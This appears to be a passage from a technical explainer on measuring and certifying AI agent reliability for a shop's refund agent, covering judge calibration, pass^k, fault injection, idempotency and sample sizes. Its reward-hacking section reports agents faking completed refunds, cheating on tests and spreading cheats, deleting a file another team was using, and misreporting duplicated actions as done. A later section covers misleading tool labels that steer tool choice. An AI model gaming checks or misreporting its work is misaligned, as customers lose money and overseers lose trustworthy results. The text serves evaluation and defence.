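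2. People label a small random sample of runs, and the judge labels the same runs. Suppose people find 10 failures and 1,000 successes, and the judge flags 9 of the failures and 20 of the successes. The estimates are t = 0.90 and f = 0.02.
3. The shop works out what apparent rate an agent exactly at the limit would get: α′ = f + (t − f) · α = 3.76%.
4. The judge labels a large separate sample of n runs, here 10,000, and flags 2.88% of them.
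5. The shop lowers the threshold to allow for chance in both samples. With m₁ labelled failures and m₀ labelled successes, the threshold is

c = α′ − z · √[ α′(1 − α′)/n + α² · t(1 − t)/m₁ + (1 − α)² · f(1 − f)/m₀ ]

For ζ = 5%, z is 1.645 and the threshold c is 2.92%. The apparent rate of 2.88% is just below c, so the agent passes. If people had labelled only 500 successes and found the same f, c would be 2.66% and the agent would not pass. A smaller calibration set makes the test stricter, as it should for a safety claim.

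The guarantee is that an agent over the limit passes with probability at most ζ, plus an error term that shrinks with the square root of each sample size. The smallest sample here is the ten labelled failures, so the 5% is approximate. Feng and colleagues say their normal approximation may be less precise when failures are rare, and suggest using exact binomial bounds then.

The guarantee holds only if both samples consist of independent runs from the same distribution, the human labels are correct, and the judge is more likely to flag a failed run than a successful one. The shop must also choose its judge on separate data, because picking whichever of five judges looks best on the calibration set would make that judge's error rates seem lower than they are.

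Feng and colleagues also derive when the judge is worth using at all. With a large judge-labelled sample, it beats testing on the human labels alone only if

(t − f)² > [ α² · t(1 − t)/R + (1 − α)² · f(1 − f)/(1 − R) ] / [ R(1 − R) ]

For an agent with a true failure rate of 1%, the left side is 0.77 and the right side is 2.28, so the judge makes the test worse. The agent would pass about 80% of the time with only the shop's 1,010 human labels, but about 53% of the time with the judge. A judge that catches 90% of failures is worth using only if it wrongly flags fewer than about 0.45% of successes.

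The method is better suited to higher failure rates. The main simulation uses a limit of 25%, and the other experiments cover toxic comments, hate speech and the safety of written answers, not agents. In these experiments, the rate of wrong certifications stayed at the intended 5%, and a good judge greatly increased the chance of certifying a model that deserved it. Prediction-powered inference, a rival method, usually certified deserving models more often, but it reveals less about the judge's flaws because it doesn't explicitly model the judge's two error rates.

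### When the answer key is wrong

A state check needs a correct final state to compare with, and the people who write that state make mistakes. Princeton HAL's leaderboard page *τ-bench (airline, original)* lists known problems in the grading or wording of 24 of the 50 airline tasks.

Cuadron and colleagues reviewed every task. In one, the answer key gave a customer a $150 certificate for a delayed flight, although the policy allows this only if the customer changes or cancels the booking, so an agent that followed the policy failed. In another, a booking with no checked bags was marked correct, but an equally valid one with three free bags was not. Some instructions were too vague, such as one to pay with "the credit card" when the customer had two. They estimated that the errors capped airline scores at about 70% and retail scores at about 92%.

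Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* ranks agents on the other 26 tasks. The highest accuracy is 83.1%, compared with 58.8% on all 50 tasks. If both rankings use the same runs, the top agent on the clean tasks passed at most about a third of the 24 flawed ones.

Cuadron and colleagues repaired the tasks instead of removing them, and GPT-5 moved from last place to first among the three models they tested. The table gives average accuracy on the airline tasks over three runs, without the safeguards they also tested.

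| Model | Original tasks | Repaired tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% |
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% |

GPT-5's apparent failure rate fell from 54.7% to 21.1% after the repairs, though some of the improvement came from clearer instructions rather than corrected answers. τ-bench's maintainers released corrected task sets in March 2026 and now mark the original repository as outdated, according to systems-analysis.ru's *Τ bench*. Older published scores are still affected by the errors.

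Much smaller errors matter to the shop. If its answer key is wrong on two of 200 requests, a perfect agent appears to fail 1% of the time, which is half the limit. Its staff will naturally recheck the key when the agent fails. They should also recheck a random sample of passes, because otherwise they will correct only the mistakes that lower the agent's score and leave those that raise it.

### Passing the check without doing the task

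Suppose the shop's state check reads the refund status in the order table. A payment call times out, but the agent still sets the status to "refunded" and closes the request. The check passes, but the customer gets no money. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent satisfies a check without doing the intended task. If an agent fails 3% of requests but hides two thirds of those failures this way, its measured failure rate will be only 1%.

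This kind of error is hard to correct statistically because the share of failures the oracle catches depends on how often the agent cheats. A correction calibrated on an agent that doesn't cheat would be wrong for one that does.

Cheating can account for much of a score. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, audited 22 models on hacking tasks. The average pass rate was 41.5%, but only 26.1% without the passes that involved cheating. Stricter instructions against cheating cut its rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, which is still too high for an oracle that has to support a 2% claim.

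The AI safety company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The score is the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of the 20 models, 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon had a rate of 8.0%. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the rate for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash was 62.8%. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared build cache deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using.

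The difference between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be chance, but smaller gaps could be. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, scored 4.1%, with an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. The shop also can't use these rates to predict how often its own agent would cheat, because the shop's requests offer different opportunities to do so. Still, the rates are a good reason to be wary of some models before testing starts.

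Testers have to look at more than the final result to catch cheating. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents easy ways to cheat and compared three detectors with human review. A language model judge worked very well in clear cases, while additional hidden tests helped only a little. UK AISI had a language model read whole trajectories from its hacking tests and checked the model against examples of cheating that people had found. AISI treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the model may miss cases, but that holds only if false alarms are rarer than missed cases.

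Asking an agent whether it cheated is not a reliable check. When AISI asked afterwards, models called their behaviour wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

It is better to make cheating difficult in the first place. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that benchmarks should be secure by design and gives benchmark designers a checklist based on eight recurring flaws. The shop's check should read the payment provider's records, which the agent can't edit, and the answer key should be somewhere the agent can't reach. The shop can also plant a tempting shortcut, such as a readable file of expected results, and log every attempt to open it.

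Cheating can spread between agents that share a memory or a message board. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. When told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before any teammate had submitted anything. After seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated. The shop should therefore clear any shared records between test runs, including records of cheats it caught.

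## Repeating runs and injecting faults

Even a perfect oracle only shows how one run went. An agent that refunds a customer correctly today may get the same request wrong tomorrow, or fail when a tool stops responding. The shop can check for both problems by repeating its test requests and deliberately making its tools fail.

### One run per task

*SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on business software, includes an expense-claim task that each model attempted three times. Qwen scored 0.80 on its first run and 0.10 on its third. Gemini scored 0.10 twice and then 0.70. A single run could therefore have made either model look better.

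Averaging over many tasks reduces this noise but doesn't remove it. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) ran six agent configurations ten times each on the coding test SWE-bench Verified. A configuration's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points between runs, so a reported improvement of two points may be luck.

*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) reports that differences between configurations explain 46.1% of the variance in scores, while differences between runs of the same configuration explain the other 53.9%. On average across the four tasks, 42% of the configurations finished in some runs but not in others. The 46.1% is also the reliability of a single run's score as a measure of its configuration. Averaging five runs would raise that reliability to about 81%, by the Spearman-Brown formula.

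The coding scores still had a standard deviation above 1.5 points when the model's temperature (the randomness in its choice of words) was set to zero. One cause of this variation is that rounding errors in the model's arithmetic depend on how many other requests the vendor's servers are processing at the time.

### pass^k

The usual measure of repeatability is pass^k, which comes from *τ-Bench*. It is the probability that k independent runs of the same task all succeed, averaged over tasks. If the agent succeeds on task t with probability pₜ, then

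pass^k = average over tasks of pₜᵏ

A tester doesn't know pₜ and has to estimate pass^k from n runs of each task, of which c succeed:

estimate = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n, so the fraction is the share of possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. With 8 successes in 10 runs and k = 3, it is 56/120 = 0.47. Cubing the observed success rate instead gives 0.51, and this shortcut is too high on average. The estimate requires at least k runs of each task.

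The similar-looking pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds. It suits a programmer who can try several patches and keep the one that works, but not a shop issuing refunds, because the shop can't make several attempts and keep only the best.

Suppose two agents both succeed 90% of the time. Agent A has a 90% chance of succeeding on any task, while agent B always fails the same tenth of the tasks and always completes the rest.

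| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean success rate | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| pass^8 | 0.43 | 0.90 |
| pass@8 | almost 1 | 0.90 |
| Chance of succeeding on eight different requests drawn at random | 0.43 | 0.43 |

As the last row shows, both agents have the same chance of getting through eight customers without a failure. pass^8 does not measure that chance. Both agents also fail 10% of requests, so they miss the shop's 2% limit by the same margin.

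A and B need different remedies. If B's failures are all on gift-card orders, the shop can send those to a clerk and B will handle the rest correctly. Nobody can predict which requests A will fail. If the shop could detect A's failures, a second attempt would usually succeed, but repeating a refund has its own risks.

Repeatability matters most when the same request is submitted many times. If an agent wrongly approves a fraudulent claim 1% of the time, someone who submits that claim 20 times has an 18% chance of getting paid. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) found that models with similar safety scores on a few samples per prompt could have quite different failure rates when sampled many times. The study covers written answers, not agents, but the same arithmetic applies to both.

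### Four dimensions of reliability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, by six researchers at Princeton, measures more than repeatability. It divides reliability into four dimensions that recur in aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries, and measures them with twelve metrics. Each metric runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Dimension | Question | Main formula |
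|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Do repeated runs give the same result? | Average over tasks of (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the observed success rate |
| Robustness | Does the agent cope with changed conditions? | Accuracy under the change ÷ normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
| Predictability | Does the agent's confidence match its results? | 1 − average of (c − y)², where c is its confidence and y is 1 for success and 0 for failure |
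| Safety | How often does it break rules, and how badly? | 1 − (share of runs with a violation) × (average severity of those violations) |

Consistency has three other metrics. One compares how often each type of action occurs in different runs, and another compares the order of the actions. The third measures variation in resources such as cost and time. It is e^(−v), where v is the standard deviation divided by the mean, averaged over the resources. An agent whose cost and time each have a standard deviation of half their mean scores 0.61.

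The Princeton team calculates robustness separately for injected faults, changes in data format and reworded instructions. It measures predictability with the Brier score, which combines calibration and discrimination, and also reports each of these separately. An agent is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 80% of the time when it is 80% confident, and it discriminates well if it is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails.

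The overall score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. It excludes safety because an average could hide a rare but catastrophic failure.

The consistency formula gives 1 to a task that the agent passes in all five runs or fails in all five, 0.36 to a task it passes four times, and 0.04 to one it passes three times. It corrects the formula in an earlier preprint, which Princeton's *Methodology* page also used in March 2026 and which gave 0 to every task without a unanimous result. The new formula's scores are slightly too high when there are few runs. An agent with a 50% chance of passing each run would average 0.20 over five runs, not 0.

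### What the Princeton team found

The team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. It used the 165 public tasks of GAIA, which require web browsing and file handling, and the 26 airline tasks of τ-bench that have no known errors. Each agent attempted every task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. In further runs, the team reworded the instructions, changed data formats, or gave each tool call a 20% chance of a fault.

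Agents that could solve a task often solved it on only some runs. They took similar types of actions from run to run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task.

Injected faults and changed formats made little difference to most agents, but rewording the instructions hurt some considerably, especially on GAIA. The team calls this counterintuitive, since a broken tool sounds more disruptive than a casually worded request.

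Calibration clearly improved in newer models. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA. Even on τ-bench, only the confidence of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 predicted failures better than chance, and only modestly. The shop therefore shouldn't rely on an agent's confidence to decide which refunds a clerk should check.

Newer models also broke fewer rules. The most common violation on τ-bench was a wrong charge or refund.

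Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* publishes the scores. In late November 2026, its newest models were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, so it didn't yet cover GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. Accuracy ranged from 16.7% to 80.0%, and overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. The most reliable agent was 74.6% accurate.

The team concludes that reliability has improved much more slowly than accuracy. Part of the difference may come from how reliability is scored. The least accurate agent scored 0.92 for robustness, so a third of its overall score had almost no room to rise. It also ranked fifth of 15 for consistent results because it kept failing the same tasks. An agent that fails five out of six tasks can therefore score 0.69 for reliability, so the score is not a probability of success.

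The study has other limits, most of which the team lists. It covers two benchmarks, with one harness each, and a language model judged the safety violations. Running the agents at temperature zero may make them look more consistent than they are in normal use. The team also had to fix its GAIA set-up after finding that agents could reach the answers, for example on websites that host copies of the benchmark.

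### Whether capable agents still need reliability tests

Two agents with the same accuracy can differ in reliability. One may fail on a fixed set of tasks that developers can identify and stop it from attempting, while the other fails unpredictably. One objection is that reliability needs no separate work because it will come as agents improve, since an agent that is always right is also perfectly consistent. The Princeton team agrees that this is true of perfect agents but replies that current ones are far from perfect.

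How much a consistency score adds to accuracy depends on how accurate the agent is. If an agent's average success rate is a, its consistency score must be at least (2a − 1)². At 80% accuracy, the score can be anywhere from 0.36 to 1, so it contains information that accuracy doesn't. At 98%, which the shop requires, the score must be at least 0.92, so an agent that meets the requirement is almost bound to be consistent on the requests in the test.

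The 98% comes from tests in which the tools worked, so it doesn't measure robustness. An agent can be right nearly every time in those tests and still fail when the payment service doesn't respond.

### A timeout after the refund

A fault-injection test of the refund agent could use a $200 order on which the shop owes the customer $80 for broken headphones.

1. The agent calls the payment tool with the amount 80.
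2. The payment service sends the money and records the refund. The test software then discards the service's reply and gives the agent a timeout error.
3. The agent assumes that the call failed and repeats it.
4. The service sends another $80. Each payment is below the $100 cap, and together they are less than she paid, so nothing blocks the second one.
5. The agent tells the customer that her $80 is on its way. The state check finds two refunds in the payment records and marks the run as a severe failure.

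An agent that never retries would pass this test, so the shop should also run a version in which the first call never reaches the payment service. The agent gets exactly the same error, but now it has to retry or the customer gets nothing.

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) reports 25,930 tests of this kind on nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. The agents used simulated services for billing, email, support tickets and other tasks, and a program used the services' own records to count the effects of the agents' actions.

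In the basic case, after a timeout, the six strongest models usually checked whether the action had gone through, and they duplicated it in only 0.5% of runs. The two weaker models in the main comparison duplicated it in 18%.

Checking whether a refund went through doesn't prevent a duplicate if the original request is still in transit. The agent finds no refund and pays again, and then the original payment arrives. With this fault, the six strongest models duplicated the action in 56% of runs. GPT-6 Astra had the lowest rate, 25%, compared with 68% for Opus 5.5. In another fault, the network delivers the same request twice and the agent gets an ordinary success message. The duplicate rate in this case was 74%, and better reasoning can't help because the agent has no sign that anything is wrong.

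Li proves that checking alone can't solve the problem of the late payment. An agent that always completes the refund must eventually pay again if the first request was lost. It can't tell a late request from a lost one until the late one arrives, so it will also pay again if the first request is late enough.

Waiting helps if the delay has a known limit. When late requests always took 90 seconds, waiting two minutes before checking gave the right result 99% of the time. When the delay varied between 40 seconds and two hours, a one-hour wait gave the right result only 84% of the time.

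Agents duplicated fewer actions when they had no way to check (13%) than when they could check (28% or more). Agents that couldn't check usually asked a person, whereas those that could trusted what they found. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed.

### What an idempotency key can and can't do

Reusing the original request's identifier, called an idempotency key, for every retry prevents much of this problem. The payment service returns the original result for any repeat and sends no more money, even if the repeat arrives late.

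When Li added an optional key to every action that needed one, agents used it in 98% of runs, and the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates occurred because some agents sent the first attempt without a key, and a few made up a new key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one. No retry with the original key produced a duplicate.

The shop's software, not the model, should therefore create the key. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes it from the agent's identity, the type of action, its contents and a block of time. The block of time could cause trouble for refunds, because the key changes if the software recomputes it for a retry in the next block. And if a customer is due two $20 refunds within one block, they could share a key, so she would get only one. It would be safer to build the key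 from the refund request's number and the item, and save it before the first call.

Keys don't help if the payment service doesn't check them. They also don't prevent a second payment if a customer opens a new request for the same headphones the next day, because the new request gets a new key. In that case, the agent has to detect that the shop has already paid.

If the shop's server crashes just after sending a refund, the key prevents a second payment when the server restarts, but the shop's records still don't show whether the first one went through.

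Xu (2026) tested this difference in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*. He recorded 96 model responses from 24 cases and replayed them through several versions of the software that carries out an agent's actions, so every version received the same decisions from the model. During the replays, he injected ten classes of fault. The study ran 7,513 trials on Windows and the same number on Linux.

The full version saved each action before sending it and used keys. After a crash, it checked the target system to find out what had happened, a step called reconciliation. It repeated none of 200 actions after crashes and repeated requests, compared with 117 of 200 for each of three simpler versions. Without reconciliation, the software still duplicated no actions, but after all 100 crashes that followed a completed action, it couldn't determine whether the action had happened. Removing the saved records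 of actions, while keeping the keys, cut successful recoveries from 300 of 300 to 200 of 300.

With these safeguards, the full version handled about one seventh as many actions per second as the simplest one. It also did not mark an action as finished without saved evidence, so when Xu caused those saves to fail, 75 of 100 actions stayed unresolved. That may be the right choice for a refund, provided a clerk sees the unresolved cases.

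Xu built all the versions himself, and both platforms replayed the same 24 cases. The zeros therefore show that the mechanisms worked in these cases, but don't establish a failure rate for other software.

In a follow-up experiment, the simpler versions repeated every alert and ticket update when replies were lost or late. They never repeated a change to a case's status, because the target accepted that change only from a particular earlier status. This suggests that the shop could also have its payment service pay a refund only if it is still due. The service would need to check the status, pay and update the status in one indivisible step.

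### From injected faults to the guarantee

A duplicate rate from a fault test applies only when the fault occurs, so the shop has to multiply it by how often that happens. Suppose each request needs one payment, and that 0.1% of payments go through but lose their reply, while another 0.1% arrive late. With Li's rates for the strongest models, the expected rate of double payments is

0.1% × 0.5% + 0.1% × 56% ≈ 0.057%

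That is more than half of the shop's 0.1% limit on unauthorised refunds, and nearly all of it comes from late payments. The fault frequencies are invented, so the shop should take real ones from its payment logs. It should also measure the duplicate rate on its own agent, because the 56% is an average over many kinds of action.

### ReliabilityBench and realistic tool faults

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) combines repeated runs with reworded requests and injected faults. Its reliability surface R(k, ε, λ) is the value of pass^k at rewording intensity ε and fault intensity λ. The experiments used 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping, with k = 2 and 1,280 runs in total. The two models tested, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, are now old.

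Moderate rewording lowered Gemini's success rate from 96.9% to 88.1%. Injecting faults into roughly 15% to 20% of tool calls lowered the success rate by 7.5 percentage points for a simple agent design and by 10 points for one that reflects on its mistakes. The simple design recovered from 38 of 47 faults and the reflective one from 35 of 52.

In ReliabilityBench, agents succeeded in 75 of 80 runs with rate limits, which reject calls when too many arrive at once, and in 79 of 80 with timeouts. ReliabilityBench identifies rate limits as the most damaging fault, but that ranking depends on a difference of four runs. The timeouts were also the harmless kind, because the test software returned the error without running the tool.

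*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) bases its faults on bug reports and code discussions from 1,774 public repositories of tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. A language model classified 57,240 discussion threads, and two researchers checked a sample of 117. Of the usable faults, 91% were permanent, meaning they recurred until someone fixed them. About 71% gave an explicit error message, and 19% silently returned wrong or malformed data.

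The team then ran two open-weight models, with 20 and 120 billion parameters, in three harnesses on 25 tasks. Each combination ran three times without the test software, three times with the software in place but changing nothing, and three times with injected faults, for a total of 1,350 runs. With faults, the average task completion score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. The agents still finished more than 90% of runs, so counting crashes would have missed most of this drop.

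The larger model did not keep a larger share of its normal score than the smaller one, but the estimate is too uncertain to rule out a modest advantage and covers only one family of models. In the transcripts the team examined, agents repeatedly treated permanent faults as temporary, retrying with slightly different inputs instead of concluding that the tool was broken. Some answered from memory. One agent that was supposed to use a unit converter scored 9.8 for fulfilling the task after doing every conversion itself. It never called the tool, so the faults could not affect it, and agents in some fault-free runs did much the same.

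### Why the fault scores differ so much

On Princeton's dashboard, 12 of the 15 agents kept at least 95% of their normal accuracy under faults, while the agents in the study by Iannillo and colleagues lost 60% of their score. The results differ largely because the two teams injected different faults and measured different things.

| Study | Injected faults | Could a failed call still take effect? | Result |
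|---|---|---|---|
| Princeton | 20% of calls, but only about 2% reached the agent | No | At least 95% of normal accuracy for 12 of 15 agents |
| Gupta | Roughly 15% to 20% of calls | Not after a timeout | Success down by 7.5 to 10 points |
| Iannillo and colleagues | Mostly permanent faults from the first call onward | Not measured | Task score down by 60% |
| Li | One fault at a chosen action | Yes | Duplicates in 0.5% to 74% of runs by the strongest models, depending on the fault |
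| Xu | Crashes, lost replies and repeated requests at chosen points | Yes | 0 of 200 actions repeated with full safeguards, 117 of 200 without |

In the Princeton test, the software that injected faults also recovered from most of them. According to the published pseudocode, it tried to recover up to three times, with success probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%. The agent therefore saw a fault on only 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 2.1% of calls, and an agent that made ten calls had about a 19% chance of seeing any. Retrying after a fault would almost certainly work, and it was safe because the failed call had never reached the tool.

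Iannillo and colleagues' software usually drew one permanent fault at the first tool call and applied it to every later call, whichever tool the agent used. This must have made many tasks impossible. The best an agent could then do was say so, and the judge gave little credit for that. One agent explained that it couldn't reach a map service, offered alternatives and scored 0 on every measure. The 60% drop therefore measures how much agents depend on working tools more than how badly they react to broken ones. The team calls its mix of faults a stress test because developers are more likely to report persistent faults.

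Both results can be right. Agents cope well with brief errors that have no side effects, but badly with tools that stay broken. Neither test would have found a double refund. The refund agent needs tests for brief faults, lasting faults, and replies lost after the money has left. If the payment service is down for a day, the agent should pass the request to a clerk and promise nothing, and the shop should count that as a success.

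### Latency and cost under load

The shop's third claim allows at most 5% of requests to exceed 60 seconds or $0.40. A test that sends one request at a time can't support this claim, because requests in production compete for the same servers. At 10,000 requests a month, the shop averages 14 an hour, but after a big sale it might get 200 an hour. If each uses 60,000 tokens (the pieces of text that models process), the agent needs 200,000 tokens a minute. If the vendor's limit is 150,000 a minute, some calls would fail or wait.

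The test should therefore send requests at the rate of the busiest hours, on a schedule that doesn't depend on the agent's replies. If the test software waits for each run to finish before it starts the next, one slow run delays the requests that should have queued behind it, and their waiting time never appears in the results. Timing should start when the customer's message arrives and exclude the time the customer spends typing.

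To find the 95th percentile response time for 1,000 requests, the tester sorts their times from fastest to slowest and takes the 950th. Runs that time out must stay in the list, because leaving them out would make the agent look faster as more runs fail. The list should also combine times from all servers and hours, because averaging hourly percentiles doesn't give the percentile for the whole period.

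A single figure, such as the median, can understate the delay a safeguard adds. On Windows, the median time for Xu's full version was only 91 milliseconds longer than for the simplest version, but the 95th percentile was 1.32 seconds longer and the 99th percentile was 1.49 seconds longer.

The chance of a slow call also grows with the number of calls in a trajectory. Suppose 1% of tool calls take longer than 60 seconds, and a refund needs six calls. If slow calls occur independently, 5.9% of refunds (1 − 0.99⁶) will include at least one. The shop would exceed its 5% limit even though every tool meets a 60-second target at the 99th percentile, so it has to time whole requests.

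The shop should record the mean cost per run as well as the 95th percentile, because the mean determines the monthly bill. Each run's cost should include retries, tool fees and the fees of any model that checks the agent's work.

Failed runs cost money too. If 1,000 runs cost $250 and resolve 900 requests, each resolved request costs about 28 cents. A model that costs $200 for the same number of runs but resolves only 700 requests costs about 29 cents per resolved request, not counting what the shop pays a clerk to handle the other 300.

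## How many runs a guarantee needs

At 25 cents a run, testing the refund agent may cost $40 or $750 million, depending on the failure rate the shop wants to rule out.

### Tests without a failure

Suppose the agent completes n runs without a failure. If its true failure probability is p and each run is an independent draw from the operational profile, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The shop can claim at 95% confidence that p is below a limit if an agent exactly at the limit would produce a clean record at most 5% of the time. Setting p to the limit gives

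(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

For small limits, n is roughly 3 divided by the limit.

| Limit on the failure probability | Clean runs needed | Cost at $0.25 a run |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 149 | $37 |
| 1% | 299 | $75 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | $750 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | $75,000 |
| 1 in a billion | about 3 billion | $750 million |

The shop therefore needs 149 clean runs for its claim about correct resolution and 2,995 for its claim about unauthorised refunds.

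The probability that a passing agent is within the limit also depends on how likely it was to be within the limit before the test, so the 95% is not that probability.

The shop must also count the tests it fails. If it changes the agent after each failed test and tries again, each new version is another chance to pass by luck. If ten versions each fail exactly 2% of requests, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes the 149-run test. Clean runs of an earlier version don't count toward the new version's 149.

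### When some runs fail

A test that allows no failures rejects many good agents. An agent that fails 1% of requests is well within the 2% limit, but it has only a 22% chance of getting through 149 runs without a failure.

The shop can allow some failures if it runs a longer test. With c failures in n runs, the exact upper bound on the failure probability, known as the Clopper-Pearson bound, is the value of p that solves

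Σⱼ₌₀ᶜ C(n, j) · pʲ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ = 0.05

The left side is the chance of seeing c failures or fewer. If the agent fails 12 of 1,000 runs, the observed failure rate is 1.2% and the upper bound is 1.94%, so the result supports the 2% limit. With 13 failures, the bound would be 2.06% and the agent would not pass.

The table shows how many runs each test needs at 95% confidence. The last column gives the chance that an agent passes if its failure rate is half the limit.

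| Failures allowed | Runs for a 2% limit | Runs for a 0.1% limit | Chance that the agent passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 149 | 2,995 | 22% |
| 1 | 236 | 4,742 | 32% |
| 5 | 523 | about 10,500 | 58% |
| 12 | about 970 | about 19,400 | 82% |

The shop has to choose a row before it starts. If it begins with the first row and moves down each time the agent fails, a bad agent gets several chances to pass and the 5% no longer holds.

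The exact bound applies only when all runs count equally. The shop's earlier test oversampled repeat claims, so its upper bound has to be approximate. The test's estimate was 1.55% with a standard error of 0.46 points, which gives an upper bound of about 1.55 + 1.645 × 0.46 = 2.3%. The test didn't support the claim because this upper bound was above the limit, even though the estimate was below it.

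### Running the same tasks again

Writing realistic test tasks takes work, so the shop may be tempted to write 30 and run each of them ten times. If all 300 runs succeed, the formula for clean records seems to support a limit of 1%. But runs of the same task tend to have the same outcome, so the second run adds less information than a new task would. If two runs of one task have a correlation of ρ, and each task has m runs, then

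effective number of runs = total runs / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

With ρ = 0.5, the 300 runs provide as much information as about 300 / 5.5 ≈ 55 independent runs, so observing no failures supports a limit of only about 5%. If runs of the same task always had the same outcome, there would be 30 effective runs and the limit would be 9.5%.

The value of 0.5 for ρ is an assumption. A clean record has no failures to show how strongly they cluster by task, so the shop would have to estimate ρ from an earlier test with some failures. The formula is also only a rough guide for clean records, because it comes from the variance of an average. It is still a good reason to spend the budget on 300 different requests if the shop wants to support a limit.

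Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate the two sources of uncertainty. For M tasks with N runs each, the variance of the average success rate is

τ²/M + q/(N · M)

Here τ² measures how much the true success probability differs between tasks, and q measures how much the outcome varies between runs of the same task. Running each task more times reduces only the second term. The correlation between two runs of the same task is τ²/(τ² + q), which links this formula to the one above.

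In a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each, the average success rate was 48%. The correct standard error was 7.3 percentage points, but treating the 400 runs as independent gave 2.5 points, which is too small by a factor of 2.9.

The first term matters when a claim extends beyond the 20 tasks tested. Enough repeated runs will show how well the agent does on those tasks, but the shop's guarantee covers future requests, so it also has to account for differences between tasks. The framework assumes that the 20 tasks are independent draws from the same population as those requests.

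Reusing the same tasks is very useful for comparing two versions of an agent. Milletarì and Kundu tested the model Qwen-3.8-27b on 104 banking support tasks before and after extra training, and its success rate rose from 47.9% to 62.4%. Each of these averages had a standard error of at least 3 points, but the standard error of the 14.5-point difference was only 1.2 points, because both versions faced the same easy and hard tasks. Despite the higher average, the new version scored lower on 28 of the 104 tasks.

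### The uncertainty of pass^k

The same framework gives an exact variance for the estimate of pass^k, the probability that k runs of the same task all succeed. For one task with true success probability s and n runs, it is

Σᵣ₌₁ᵏ wᵣ · (s²ᵏ⁻ʳ − s²ᵏ), where wᵣ = C(k, r) · C(n − k, k − r) / C(n, k)

The estimate averages over every possible group of k runs, and many of these groups overlap. The weight wᵣ is the chance that two randomly chosen groups share exactly r runs.

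For a task with 8 successes in 10 runs, the estimate of pass^3 is 0.47. The true success rate s is unknown, so the tester uses the observed rate of 0.8 in the variance formula. The weights are 0.525, 0.175 and 0.008, which give a variance of 0.062 and a standard error of 0.25. Ten runs therefore give very little information about pass^3 on a single task.

Averaging over 100 similar tasks would reduce the standard error for those tasks to 0.025. For a claim about new tasks, the tester must also add the variance of s³ between tasks, divided by 100, to the square of that standard error.

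If all ten runs succeed, the formula gives an estimated standard error of zero, but the agent could still fail on other runs. At 95% confidence, its true success probability could be as low as 74%, in which case pass^3 would be 0.41.

### Certifying a single step

Testers can also bound a single step of a task. Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh (2025), in *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection*, did this for selecting a tool from an open registry, where anyone can publish tools. A search program picked the ten best matches from about 300 tools, and a language model chose one.

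In each trial, another model added five misleading tools to the pool, observed which tool the agent chose, and wrote new ones for the next round. A trial counted as a success only if the agent chose a suitable tool in all ten rounds. Yeon and colleagues ran 1,000 trials for each test and calculated a Clopper-Pearson bound.

The four models tested, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, chose a suitable tool from the ordinary pool 71% to 77% of the time. When the added tools carried labels such as "[official]", or were near-copies that crowded out the right tool, the success rate was at most about 20%, at 95% confidence.

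The comparison exaggerates the effect because the first figure is for one choice and the second is for ten in a row. For Llama-3.1 8B, the bound after a single round was 50% with misleading labels and 55% with near-copies, still far below its ordinary accuracy.

This certificate is an upper bound on success, so it can show that an agent is unreliable but not that it is good enough to use. For that, the shop would need a lower bound, which it can calculate from the same kind of trials. Both bounds apply only to the stated way of adding tools. When the misleading labels didn't adapt to the agent's choices, the upper bound was 37% instead of 20%, and a more capable attacker might push it below 20%.

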